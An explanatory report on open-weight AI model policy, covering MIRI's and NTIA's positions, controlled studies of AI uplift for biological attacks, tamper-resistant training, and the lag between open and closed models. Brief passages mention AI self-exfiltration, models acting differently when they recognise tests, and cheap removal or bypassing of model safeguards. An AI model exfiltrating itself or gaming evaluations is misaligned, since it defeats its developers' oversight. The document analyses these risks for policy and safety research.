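MIRI based its standard on the difficulty of finding out what a model can do. Developers can't reliably predict a model's abilities before training, and can't rule out dangerous ones afterwards. New prompting methods, added software tools and fine-tuning may later bring out abilities that nobody found in testing. A developer that has already published the weights can't then withdraw them.

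To test for misuse, MIRI proposed having people try to get the model's help with dangerous tasks such as developing biological weapons, using every feasible improvement to the model. Some of the testers would have to come from outside the company. If they failed, and had good reason to think they had brought out the model's full abilities, the developer might treat it as safe to release. OpenAI did something similar with gpt-oss the following year, when it altered the model before testing it.

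Tests for dangerous autonomy are harder, because a model may recognize a test and behave differently. MIRI cited Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus as an early example. MIRI was particularly worried about self-exfiltration, in which an AI system copies its own weights to a place where its developer can't monitor it. A large company might learn to contain such a system, but if the weights were public, a small or careless group could run it without the same precautions.

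If testing can't rule out dangerous abilities, no developer of a powerful model can be confident that release is safe, and this standard would block every future model above some level of general ability. MIRI did not say what that level was. It could accept the open models of 2024 because it thought they were too weak to be dangerous, not because tests had proved them safe.

MIRI discussed two technical ways around the problem. A model could be made to run only on certain chips, so stolen or leaked weights would be useless without them. Researchers were also studying "self-destructing" models, trained to be especially hard to fine-tune for specified harmful tasks. If this worked without developers listing every dangerous task in advance, MIRI thought it might make some models safe to release. It wouldn't help with a model that already had dangerous abilities.

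MIRI also estimated that open models might match the closed models of early 2024 by early 2026. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model released in December 2023, was roughly as good as GPT-3.5, which dated from March 2022, and this suggested a lag of almost two years. MIRI called the estimate naive, and it relied on only one pair of models. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, thought rising costs and greater secrecy might make the lag longer. The lag turned out to be shorter than MIRI estimated. By August 2025, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss could be altered to do about as well on external biology tests as o3, a closed model much newer than those of early 2024.

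### The evidence in NTIA's report

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) appeared on 30 July 2024. It accepted the Stanford and Princeton researchers' main request and assessed marginal risks and benefits. A risk or benefit counted as marginal only if it met three conditions:

1. It is different in size for open models than for closed ones.
2. It is greater than for other technologies, such as search engines, and for smaller AI models.
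3. It comes from future open models and goes beyond what already published models make possible.

NTIA applied the third condition to policies that would restrict release, since such a policy can't remove weights that people already have. This makes sense for a single decision, but the baseline rises with every release, so the danger can still grow in small steps. NTIA wrote that the existence of unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to release another equally unsafe one, but it didn't say how officials should apply both principles at once.

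By mid-2024, researchers hadn't shown that AI models gave any uplift on tasks related to weapons of mass destruction compared with information on the internet. NTIA went further in the best-known sentence of its report, stating that no current model, open or closed, gave any such uplift. On the same page, however, it wrote that it remained unclear how the information from open models compares with what people can find through closed models or search engines, and it warned that earlier tests might not have covered all the available models.

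NTIA rightly noted that someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill as well as information. The agency expected the risk to grow if future models became better at multi-step reasoning, or if developers trained them on confidential or carefully selected data about weapons.

The evidence on cyberattacks was also mixed. NTIA cited a case in which Llama 2 may have helped attackers obtain employees' login details. Attackers could use open models to write malware and convincing phishing emails, and fine-tuning a published model is far cheaper than training one. But attackers already had free tools such as Metasploit, and some might not bother to change methods that worked. NTIA thought that in the near term, open models might help attackers most with phishing and similar tricks.

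Open models also helped defenders, who could adapt them to detect threats without sending sensitive data to another company. Researchers without a model of their own could use them to study safety. NTIA noted that many developers did their most effective defensive research internally, so the benefit to defenders was uncertain as well.

The report considered closed models easier to safeguard than open ones. People could sometimes get past a closed model's safeguards, but its developer could check their requests or add safety examples during fine-tuning. These methods don't work reliably once others hold the weights. NTIA therefore agreed with safety advocates about how releasing weights affects safeguards, but disagreed with them about what to do before anyone had shown serious harm.

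NTIA acknowledged that its method also had a basic limitation. Most research examines models that developers have already released, so it reveals little about the next one. Evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after somebody had published the dangerous weights. MIRI had used almost the same point to argue for requiring confidence before release, while NTIA used it to argue for building a better warning system.

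### The decision and the monitoring plan

NTIA considered three broad options: restricting open weights, continuously evaluating them while preparing to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose continuous evaluation. Its *Recommendations* found too little evidence to justify restrictions or rule them out permanently. It also argued that a ban would stop researchers and officials from learning about the technology, making the missing evidence harder to collect.

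That argument is weaker for a model that might do catastrophic harm. Officials could learn about such a model by giving selected researchers access, as NTIA recommended for closed models.

NTIA's plan was for the government to collect evidence, evaluate it, and act if necessary. To collect evidence, the government would develop standard tests and support outside research. It would also encourage audits, or require them where it had the authority. NTIA was particularly interested in closed models that were ahead of the open ones, because their abilities would probably appear in open models later. It wanted the government to decide which models should be tested before anyone published their weights, and to make the results public as far as possible.

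Officials would also keep a list of possible harms, including unlikely ones. For each harm, they would choose warning signs, a threshold for each sign, and possible responses. For example, they might regularly measure how much the best closed model helps novices with a difficult laboratory procedure. If the improvement passed the threshold, they could tighten DNA screening, or consider keeping models with that ability on their developers' servers. A fixed threshold would also help officials notice a danger that had grown in small steps, as long as they didn't raise the threshold with every release.

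The government would track what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it, to evaluate the evidence. If the runway were two years, and officials needed six months to confirm a dangerous ability and a year to make a rule, they would finish six months before an open model had the ability. With a runway of one year, an open model would have the ability six months before the rule took effect. If a company published a new frontier model without first offering it as a closed service, there would be no runway.

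NTIA was doubtful about relying on a model's size. Meta's Llama 3 8B had eight billion weights, too few to meet the order's definition, but it beat the seventy-billion-weight version of Llama 2 on several tests. The agency suggested that officials could start with training computation, then look at nine other factors, including training data, tested abilities and how many people use the model.

If a threshold was crossed, the government's strictest option would be to ban a model's distribution altogether, including access through an API. It could also require a licence before release, allow only hosted access, or tell websites not to carry certain weights. NTIA thought officials should consider such steps only if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. It often expected other measures to work better, such as controls on physical materials or stronger filters for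 phishing emails.

The plan was ambitious given that, by NTIA's own account, the government couldn't yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively. NTIA did not set the thresholds, choose the warning signs for each danger or examine in detail what existing law allowed. It named export controls or a new act of Congress as possible legal grounds, and warned that any restriction would need constitutional analysis.

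### Which requests NTIA adopted

Supporters of open release got most of what they wanted in the short term. Developers could go on publishing weights, including at the frontier, as Databricks had asked. In its fact sheet, the agency announced policy recommendations "in support of making the key components of powerful AI models widely available" (NTIA, 2024). The fact sheet was more favorable in tone than the report, which kept restrictions as an option for the future. The Center for Data Innovation had wanted policymakers to reject such restrictions because it thought they wouldn't work.

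NTIA accepted the Center for AI Policy's first request almost in full, making better monitoring and prediction the core of its plan. It kept the center's second request, to prevent high-risk weights from becoming widely available, as a possible response. The Future Society had wanted thresholds linked to safeguards, and NTIA adopted that structure without setting the threshold levels. Meta's request for common testing standards also succeeded, although NTIA was more willing to make audits compulsory than many of the companies probably liked.

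NTIA rejected MIRI's main request, which was that developers be confident a release was safe. It instead wanted the government to show that the risk was large enough to justify stopping a release. Anderljung and colleagues disagreed with Kapoor and colleagues over the same question. NTIA softened its position by recommending tests before release, but a poor or uncertain result would not by itself have stopped a developer from publishing.

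These similarities don't prove that any one submission changed NTIA's mind. Several groups asked for the same things, and the agency also held public events and spoke to experts. The report does show that NTIA accepted the advocates' factual claims that release is irreversible, that users can remove safeguards, and that evidence may come too late.

### After the order's revocation

President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than six months after NTIA published its report. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policies, lists the order as defunct. The revocation removed the basis for the order's reporting rules for large models. The monitoring plan was only advice, so there was nothing to repeal. But it needed new staff, new tests and agreed thresholds,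 and the administration that had asked for it was no longer in office.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration took a more favourable view of open weights. It treated American open models as valuable to business, research and the country's influence abroad, and left developers to decide whether to release their weights. It also gave NTIA the new task of bringing people together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models. The administration planned to export American AI too, and one expert in CSIS's *Unpacking the Trump Administration’s Plan to Win the AI Race* wanted much more money for those exports because of competition from China in emerging markets. Senators had worried in 2023 about the misuse of American weights, and the White House was now also concerned that other countries would build on Chinese ones.

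Some of NTIA's ideas about testing returned in a different form in Executive Order 14409, which the White House issued on 2 June 2026. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) described the order as a cybersecurity measure on its face. It gave agencies 60 days to decide which models were powerful enough for the government to want early access. The government would then request up to 30 days of access before release, according to CIO Dive. A company about to publish weights would have its last chance to act on a bad result during those 30 days. But a request for access is much weaker than the licensing that Matheny and Bengio had wanted in 2023, and a month is very little time to make policy.

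## Whether open models add to the risk of biological attack

Biological attack was the most concrete danger that safety advocates cited. Amodei told senators in July 2023 that within two to three years AI might supply all the knowledge people lacked to carry one out. An important reason NTIA decided in 2024 not to recommend restrictions on open weights was that nobody had shown that AI helped people make biological weapons more than the internet did.

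Researchers have tested whether models add to this risk by asking them difficult questions about laboratory work, by giving people a model and grading the plans they write, and by putting people in a laboratory to see whether they can do the work. Success on one kind of test doesn't guarantee success on the next, since someone who can explain a procedure may be unable to carry it out. Most of the studies used closed models, so they are evidence about open models only if the open ones are about as capable.

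### The Llama 2 experiment

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues tested an open model in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023). They recruited 17 people around Boston, from beginners to graduate students in biology, and asked them to play bioterrorists trying to obtain the virus that caused the 1918 influenza pandemic. The researchers chose this virus because they thought it very probably wouldn't spread today, since people have some immunity to its descendants.

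The participants put their requests to two versions of the largest Llama 2 model: Meta's chat version and a copy that outside developers had fine-tuned, for about $200, to answer anything. Participants had to state their malicious intentions openly because the researchers wanted to imitate a future model that nobody could trick. People could often trick the models of 2023 by disguising a request, but if everyone asked openly, Meta's version would refuse as reliably as a perfectly safeguarded model.

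Meta's version refused almost every time, while the altered copy nearly always tried to help. None of the participants collected all the necessary information in one to three hours, although one came very close. The researchers then questioned the altered copy themselves and found that it could supply everything in about half an hour to a user who recognized its mistakes, though recognizing them would require already knowing a fair amount of virology.

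The experiment showed that removing the safeguards was cheap and gave users access to whatever information the model contained. Gopal and colleagues went much further, writing that releasing the weights of future, more capable models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents, "no matter how robustly safeguarded" the models were. That conclusion follows only if a model helps people more than the sources they already have, which the study didn't test because it had no comparison group that used only the internet.

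Their proposal was milder than a ban. A developer who published a model's weights, or failed to keep them secure, would be liable for any damage above a catastrophic threshold, whoever caused it, and would have to carry insurance. Owners of nuclear power plants already have similar liability. Insurers would charge more for models with greater biological abilities, which would give developers a reason to pay for good tests.

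One critic replied that hardly anyone would have released open-source software if governments had required such insurance for it in 1995. The comparison is a little unfair, because Gopal and colleagues wanted insurance to cost nothing for a model that offered no feasible path to catastrophe. A bigger problem is that insurers would have had to price a risk that nobody had measured.

### The missing comparison

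In *Propaganda or Science*, published in November 2023, the blogger 1a3orn argued that anyone who wanted to restrict open models on biological grounds had to show two things: that a model provides information people can't easily get elsewhere, and that lacking this information is a serious obstacle to making a weapon. Information about atomic bombs fails the second test. Physics textbooks are freely available because a bomb-maker's main problem is getting refined uranium.

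Gopal and colleagues had not shown that beginners needed AI to find the necessary information. They had compiled their checklist of it from public sources, so experts could clearly find it without AI, but nobody had measured how much of it beginners could find without AI. They answered that models make information easier to find and understand, and that people are more likely to try something that looks easy. 1a3orn pointed out that somebody could have made the same argument against Google.

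1a3orn also followed up every citation about biological risk in the paper by Seger and colleagues. The best evidence came from Anthropic, including Amodei's testimony, but outsiders couldn't see the data. Another cited author had written that it was an "open question" how much better models were than search engines. The one experiment on the subject had students without graduate training in science ask chatbots how to cause a pandemic, and it had no internet-only group either. Other advocates, including the Center for AI Safety, had cited the same experiment.

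Open Philanthropy funded much of this research, and 1a3orn suspected that it was paying for studies to cite in support of a conclusion it had already reached. Commenters replied that Open Philanthropy had also funded the institute behind a paper 1a3orn cited approvingly, which argued that knowledge isn't the main obstacle to making a weapon. The funding is a reason to read the studies closely, but the missing control group is just as serious a flaw whoever funded them.

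Supporters of the policy paper replied, more convincingly, that it was about future models, so weak evidence about existing ones didn't refute it. 1a3orn admitted paying too little attention to this distinction, but complained that the paper combined predictions about models in the indefinite future with advice to start acting soon.

In the same discussion, one of Gopal's co-authors accepted that an internet-only group would have made the study much more rigorous, and that the results did not show that current open models significantly raised the risk from non-experts. But the co-author defended the forecast, arguing that a good model works like a cheap private tutor, answering questions that a beginner in a laboratory would otherwise take to a senior student. The co-author asked whether the critics would bet that such models would have almost no effect on ordinary biological research over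 the next three to ten years.

The same knowledge helps people cure diseases and spread them, which is a good argument that models will eventually give attackers some uplift. It doesn't show how large the uplift will be, or whether it will remove the obstacle that actually stops attackers. Several commenters thought practical skill and equipment were much harder to get than information.

An employee of SecureBio, where several of Gopal's co-authors worked, explained that biosecurity researchers often have evidence they think would be dangerous to publish. That is a legitimate reason for silence, since a convincing public demonstration might also serve as instructions. But as 1a3orn answered, people who want new laws based on secret information have to be especially careful with the reasoning they do publish.

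### Two controlled trials

In January 2024, two groups published studies with a comparison that earlier research had lacked, between people using a language model and people using only the internet. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND exercise in which 12 teams of three researchers played attackers. Each researcher had up to 80 hours over seven weeks to help write their team's plan for one of four scenarios, such as an attack by a doomsday cult. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a language model from the summer of 2023.

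Experts in biology and security then scored the plans from 1 to 9. Mouton and colleagues combined the biological and operational scores with a geometric mean, which penalizes a plan that is weak in either respect. For example, one team scored 4.5 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, so its overall score was

√(4.5 × 1.25) ≈ 2.4,

while an ordinary average would have been 2.9.

Teams with a model averaged 3.30, and teams without one averaged 3.52. The difference was not statistically significant, and none of the plans was good enough to use.

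The exercise is limited as evidence about open weights because one of the two models refused so many detailed questions that its users kept going back to Google. An attacker with an open model could remove the refusals. Mouton and colleagues partly addressed this by adding a team skilled at getting around safeguards. That team's plan scored 5.24, the highest of all, but from its chat logs, the team seemed to have benefited mainly from reading scientific papers carefully. The experts also did not formally discuss its plan, a step that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

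OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial, with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the internet, and OpenAI randomly chose half of each group to use GPT-4 as well. Participants answered five research questions, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and experts graded the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

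The biologists had a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, so their half of the trial resembled the use of an open model without safeguards, although GPT-4 was closed.

On a ten-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. It raised completeness by 0.82 and 0.41 points, respectively. None of these differences was statistically significant. The biologists may have gained more because they knew what to ask, or because their version didn't refuse requests. The trial can't separate these explanations, since the students used ordinary GPT-4 and spent some of their time trying to get past its safeguards.

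OpenAI was surprised by how much dangerous information people could already find with a quick search. Because bioterrorism is still rare, it thought laboratory access and expertise were more likely to be the main obstacles. Mouton and colleagues examined a record of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years and found that only 36 involved a biological weapon, with a median of zero deaths. This record supports 1a3orn's view that information is not the main obstacle. It is less reassuring about future attacks, because none of the past attackers had an expert tutor.

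### What a null result means

The two trials did not prove that AI gave attackers no help, though many readers took them that way. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought that even the researchers might have overstated their results. RAND had tested only whether language models improved written plans, but it announced that they do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group. NTIA's statement six months later that no current model gave any uplift has the same weakness.

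According to a significance test on the RAND exercise, if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 0.22 points 64% of the time. That doesn't mean there is a 64% probability that the models were useless. With only 12 teams of varying skill, chance can easily produce a gap of that size, but it can also hide a real effect.

It is more informative to ask which true effects would fit the data. Mouton and colleagues reported a test statistic of −0.49, which is the gap divided by its standard error (a measure of how much the gap would vary if they repeated the exercise). The standard error was therefore

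0.22 ÷ 0.49 ≈ 0.45 points.

With so few teams, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.2 standard errors in each direction:

−0.22 ± (2.2 × 0.45) ≈ −1.2 to +0.8.

So the results are consistent with the models making plans anywhere from 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. An improvement of 0.8 would have raised the average internet-only plan from 3.5 to 4.3. On RAND's scale, that is roughly the difference between a plan that needs substantial revisions and one that needs some more effort. The exercise is good evidence that the models of 2023 did not turn these researchers into competent attackers, but fairly weak evidence that they gave no help.

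OpenAI's result also depended on how strict a standard it set for statistical significance. It made 50 comparisons between the groups, covering five measures on each of five tasks for both biologists and students. At the usual 5% standard, two or three of those would look significant by chance even if GPT-4 didn't help. OpenAI therefore required stronger evidence for each comparison. One way to do this is to divide 5% by 50, which sets the standard at 0.1%. None of the differences met the stricter standard, but OpenAI noted that the improvement in total accuracy would have been significant if that had been the only comparison.

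Both standards have drawbacks. The correction exists because a researcher who can pick a measure after seeing the results will usually find something significant. But it reduces false alarms by making real effects easier to miss. That is sensible when the question is whether to sell a new drug. When the question is whether a model could help someone start a pandemic, a missed danger may do far more harm than a false alarm, as OpenAI pointed out.

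No trial of this kind could rule out an effect that is small but still matters. Suppose an open model raised the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 30 million people by a tenth of a percentage point. The expected toll would be

0.001 × 30,000,000 = 30,000 deaths a year.

A trial in which a hundred volunteers answer questions for an afternoon could never detect a change of a tenth of a percentage point in the risk. But people could use the same arithmetic to argue against almost any technology if they could make up the figure. Advocates of restriction still need evidence that the figure is realistic, and the trials of January 2024 didn't provide it.

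### Expert knowledge and better plans

The evidence about what models know changed quickly. In 2025, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety introduced the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to troubleshoot laboratory experiments, a skill people usually learn from colleagues rather than books. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and 172 of its 279 questions include images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI's closed model o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), which evaluates AI models.

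Open models soon matched experts on questions in virology too. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that a model built for programming scored roughly level with the human experts on the virology test, though no higher than other open models and sometimes lower. Every model in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, including the open ones, beat the average human score of 40% on a separate set of 350 virology questions from SecureBio.

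These scores suggest that models can do more than repeat published information, because a virologist whose experiment has failed can't easily look up the answer to her particular problem. However, experts wrote the questions in technical language and included all the relevant details. A beginner may not know which details matter, what to ask next or when the answer is wrong.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. The unsigned online review *Bioweapons* attributes the decision specifically to biological concerns, and describes the company's models as approaching the level that would require such protection. Anthropic took this precaution slightly earlier than Amodei had forecast to the Senate, but that doesn't confirm the forecast, because the forecast came from Anthropic too.

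Anthropic's trials suggest that uplift is growing. In March 2025, it reported that its models gave novices some help in planning an attack, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. A year later, while testing Claude Mythos Preview, it found that biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on planning tasks when they had AI and 0.37 when they had only the internet. The difference was statistically significant and much larger than the one OpenAI had found among biologists two years earlier, but the graders still didn't consider any plan fully workable.

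Anthropic and OpenAI used different tasks, so comparing their results doesn't measure progress precisely. Anthropic also competes with open models, which makes outside studies particularly valuable. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that frontier models with tools such as web search were increasingly able to plan workable laboratory procedures.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) provides the clearest result for novices. Participants worked on eight sets of biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The whole interval is far above 1, so chance is a very poor explanation for the difference.

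Four of the problem sets also had scores from experts who used only the internet, and the novices with AI outscored those experts on three of them. But the novices often scored lower than the models did working alone.

A ratio can make a modest ability look impressive, though. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* gives novices' accuracy as about 5% without AI and 17% with it (these rounded figures give a ratio closer to 3.4). If that is right, novices with AI still got about five out of six answers wrong, which makes the help of little use to someone who has to get every step of a long procedure right.

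Nearly 90% of participants also reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, so an attacker would gain less by switching to an open model.

### Novices in the laboratory

Planning studies can't settle whether practical skill is the real obstacle. Testing that requires beginners to work in a laboratory, and earlier studies that did this had ten participants or fewer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience.

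The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks, both groups worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody told them how to do the tasks or which materials to use. The companies switched off the separate filters that screen for dangerous requests, and the people judging the results didn't know who had used AI.

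| Result | AI and the internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell culture task, among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Hong and colleagues had chosen the result in the first row in advance as the most important, and it shows no benefit from AI. Only the difference in the last row was statistically significant. That difference deserves some caution because it leaves out people who dropped out, who may differ from those who stayed.

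AI seemed to help people get started and keep going. The AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and finished the cell culture task about six days sooner. Models gave good instructions for routine procedures but often made mistakes with genetic sequences, and beginners were poorly equipped to notice them. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

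The lack of a significant difference does not show that AI was useless. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Hardly anyone in either group succeeded, leaving very few successes to compare. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

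A trial would need roughly 250 to 300 people in each group, more than three times as many as this one had, to detect a rise in success from 6.6% to 13.2% four times out of five. The researchers also pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned one. Still, it makes a very large uplift for beginners unlikely, at least with the models of mid-2025.

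Experts overestimated how many beginners would succeed, with or without AI, which suggests that laboratory work is a bigger obstacle than they had thought. This is good evidence for 1a3orn's second condition. But participants found growing cells easier than the researchers had expected, so the difficulty varies a lot between tasks.

A real attacker would have a harder job than the trial's participants in some respects, because the trial provided a fully equipped laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and let people do them separately instead of as one continuous project. But an attacker could also do better, since he might have more than eight weeks, some training in biology or a newer model. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

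People with some training may be the more urgent concern. They can ask better questions and catch a model's errors, and they need less help to become dangerous. The planning studies suggest that AI now helps such people considerably, but none of the studies described here tested trained biologists in a laboratory.

### From closed models to open ones

The same three kinds of test look quite different for closed and open models.

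| Kind of test | Closed models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | o3 beat 94% of expert virologists | Code World Model was about level with experts, and some other open models did better |
| Planning, compared with the internet alone | No significant uplift with the models of 2023, but a significant one for biologists in Anthropic's 2026 trial | Gopal and colleagues had no internet-only group |
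| Laboratory work, compared with the internet alone | No significant uplift in the core tasks, with a best estimate of 1.42 for a typical task | None of these trials tested an open model |

The blanks in the last column matter less than they seem to, because a model's answers are equally helpful whether or not its weights are public. OpenAI's altered gpt-oss did about as well on outside biology tests as o3, one of the models available to participants in the laboratory trial. Anyone could download gpt-oss by the time the trial ended in August 2025. The trial is therefore a reasonable guide to what a beginner could have got from a 2025 open model with its safeguards removed, but a poor guide to the open models of late 2026, which are considerably stronger.

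Specialized AI tools, which scientists use to design proteins and other biological molecules, are also part of the problem. Most are already open and have no safeguards, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. Using them takes expertise, but Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Transformer he expected that people would soon be able to put their questions to an AI agent, which would run the tools and explain the results in plain language. If so, a capable open language model would make the existing open tools more dangerous, and tests of the language model alone would underestimate the risk.

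When safety advocates made their demands in 2023, they knew that anyone could cheaply remove an open model's safeguards, but not whether an unrestricted model would help an attacker more than a search engine would. The public evidence consisted of uncontrolled experiments and a summary of Anthropic's private research. This evidence justified better tests, and perhaps caution about much stronger models, but it did not show that the open models of the time were dangerous.

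The knowledge part of their forecast has held up well. Models now beat most experts on difficult virology questions, open models are close behind, and AI clearly improves people's answers and plans. The part about laboratory work remains uncertain, because the only large trial found at most a modest benefit for beginners and used models that are now more than a year old. An open model with expert knowledge and no working safeguards probably adds to the risk of biological attack, mainly by helping people who already have some training, but nobody has measured how much it adds.

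## What holding back weights can achieve once others release theirs

Safety training on open models has proved easy to remove. That leaves developers two main ways to limit the danger from a capable model. They can build safeguards that survive attempts to remove them, or keep the weights private and give everyone else time to prepare. Both approaches depend on what other developers do, and by 2026 the strongest open models came from Chinese companies.

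### Building safeguards that last

Ordinary safety training leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights, so an attacker only has to undo the refusals. Tamper-resistant training is meant to make that harder. In one method, the developer repeatedly simulates an attack during training by trying to retrain the model for a harmful purpose, then adjusts the weights so that the next attempt is less effective.

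*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) describes an early method, which the researchers used to restrict a model's knowledge of weapons and to protect its refusals of harmful requests. They reported that it was the first method to withstand the attacks in their tests, and concluded that progress on tamper resistance was possible. A method that withstands one team's tests may still fail against an attack the team didn't think of, and someone who has downloaded the weights can keep trying new attacks for years.

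Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Before training, the developer removes text on subjects such as growing dangerous viruses. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) presents this kind of filtering as a way to make open models tamper-resistant. Removing a model's refusals gives access to abilities it already has, but someone who wants a filtered model to know virology has to collect the missing material and train the model on it.

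A model can still read documents that were filtered out of its training data, so an attacker may be able to paste in the missing papers or connect the model to a search engine. This helps experts, who know which papers to look for, more than beginners. The developer also has to choose the filter before an expensive training run, and a filter broad enough to catch everything dangerous might remove biology that vaccine researchers need. Filtering works poorly against hacking because a model learns to attack software largely by learning to program.

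The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) concluded in July 2026 that no current approach guarantees safety, though combining several could meaningfully reduce the risk. AISI tested two leading Chinese open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found that their safeguards were barely an obstacle. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that simple techniques bypassed the safeguards of Z.ai's next model between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. Fasano, Fleischer and their colleagues, who wrote it, work for Anthropic, which sells a competing closed model, but AISI has no such interest and had found much the same with GLM-5.2. Better safeguards therefore do little good unless the developers of the strongest open models use them.

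### Protections that only a closed model keeps

Supporters of open release correctly reply that people can misuse closed models too, and that thieves can steal those models' weights. Most of the novices in the trial by Zhang and colleagues, for instance, had little trouble with the models' safeguards.

But the developer of a closed model can still respond to misuse and, as AISI notes, control who has access, so it can give different people different versions. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, only to trusted defenders. Fasano and colleagues also found that the simple attacks that worked on GLM-5.3 failed against Claude models with safeguards. A skilled attacker might still get past those safeguards, but there are far fewer skilled attackers than unskilled ones.

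Someone who steals a closed model's weights can do everything with them that they could do with open weights. At first only the thief has them, whereas an open release gives them to everyone at once. A foreign intelligence service would probably keep stolen weights to itself, but a criminal or an activist might post them online, as someone did with the first LLaMA model. A company that keeps its weights closed but guards them badly may therefore delay their spread very little.

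### Measuring the gap

In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed closed ones by about a year, according to Time. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released that July, had taken about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the average lag at 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months.

The eight-month difference between the two figures comes largely from how Epoch measured the lag, not from a sudden gain by open models. The second figure is an average going back to January 2023, so it covers much of the same period as the first. By October 2025, Epoch was using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. On that index, Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model of its day, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, briefly closing the gap.

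Epoch AI calculated its May 2026 estimate in three steps:

1. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, find the best open model available.
2. Find the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that open model. The time since then is the lag for that day.
3. Average the daily lags.

The result was a lag of four months. For example, Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026, above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, 18 November 2025). If an open model has to score higher than a closed one to catch up with it, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind.

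Epoch used a looser test because the scores are uncertain. It recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. An open model can therefore count as level with a closed one that beats it in 95% of them. When Epoch required a higher score instead, the average lag rose from four months to six.

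The true gap may be longer still. Developers can tune their models to public benchmarks, and Epoch thought it plausible that open developers did this more. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Closed developers also don't always release their best models, and Epoch could only include models with enough public results.

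Another way to describe the gap is by the length of the tasks that models can complete. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data to estimate a lag of about 4.4 months. The length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months on the same estimate, so the best closed model can do tasks about

2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long as the best open one. Mozilla favours open models, but its estimate is close to Epoch's.

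The gap also depends on the skill. In AISI's tests of hacking ability, GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI trusted the result from the simulated networks less because it had far fewer of them than short tasks, and because it couldn't tell whether a model got stuck for lack of hacking skill or because it couldn't carry out a long plan. It also warned that open models might not soon repeat the large jump that closed models made in April 2026. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* based its estimate on GLM-5.3 and a version of Epoch's index for hacking skills.

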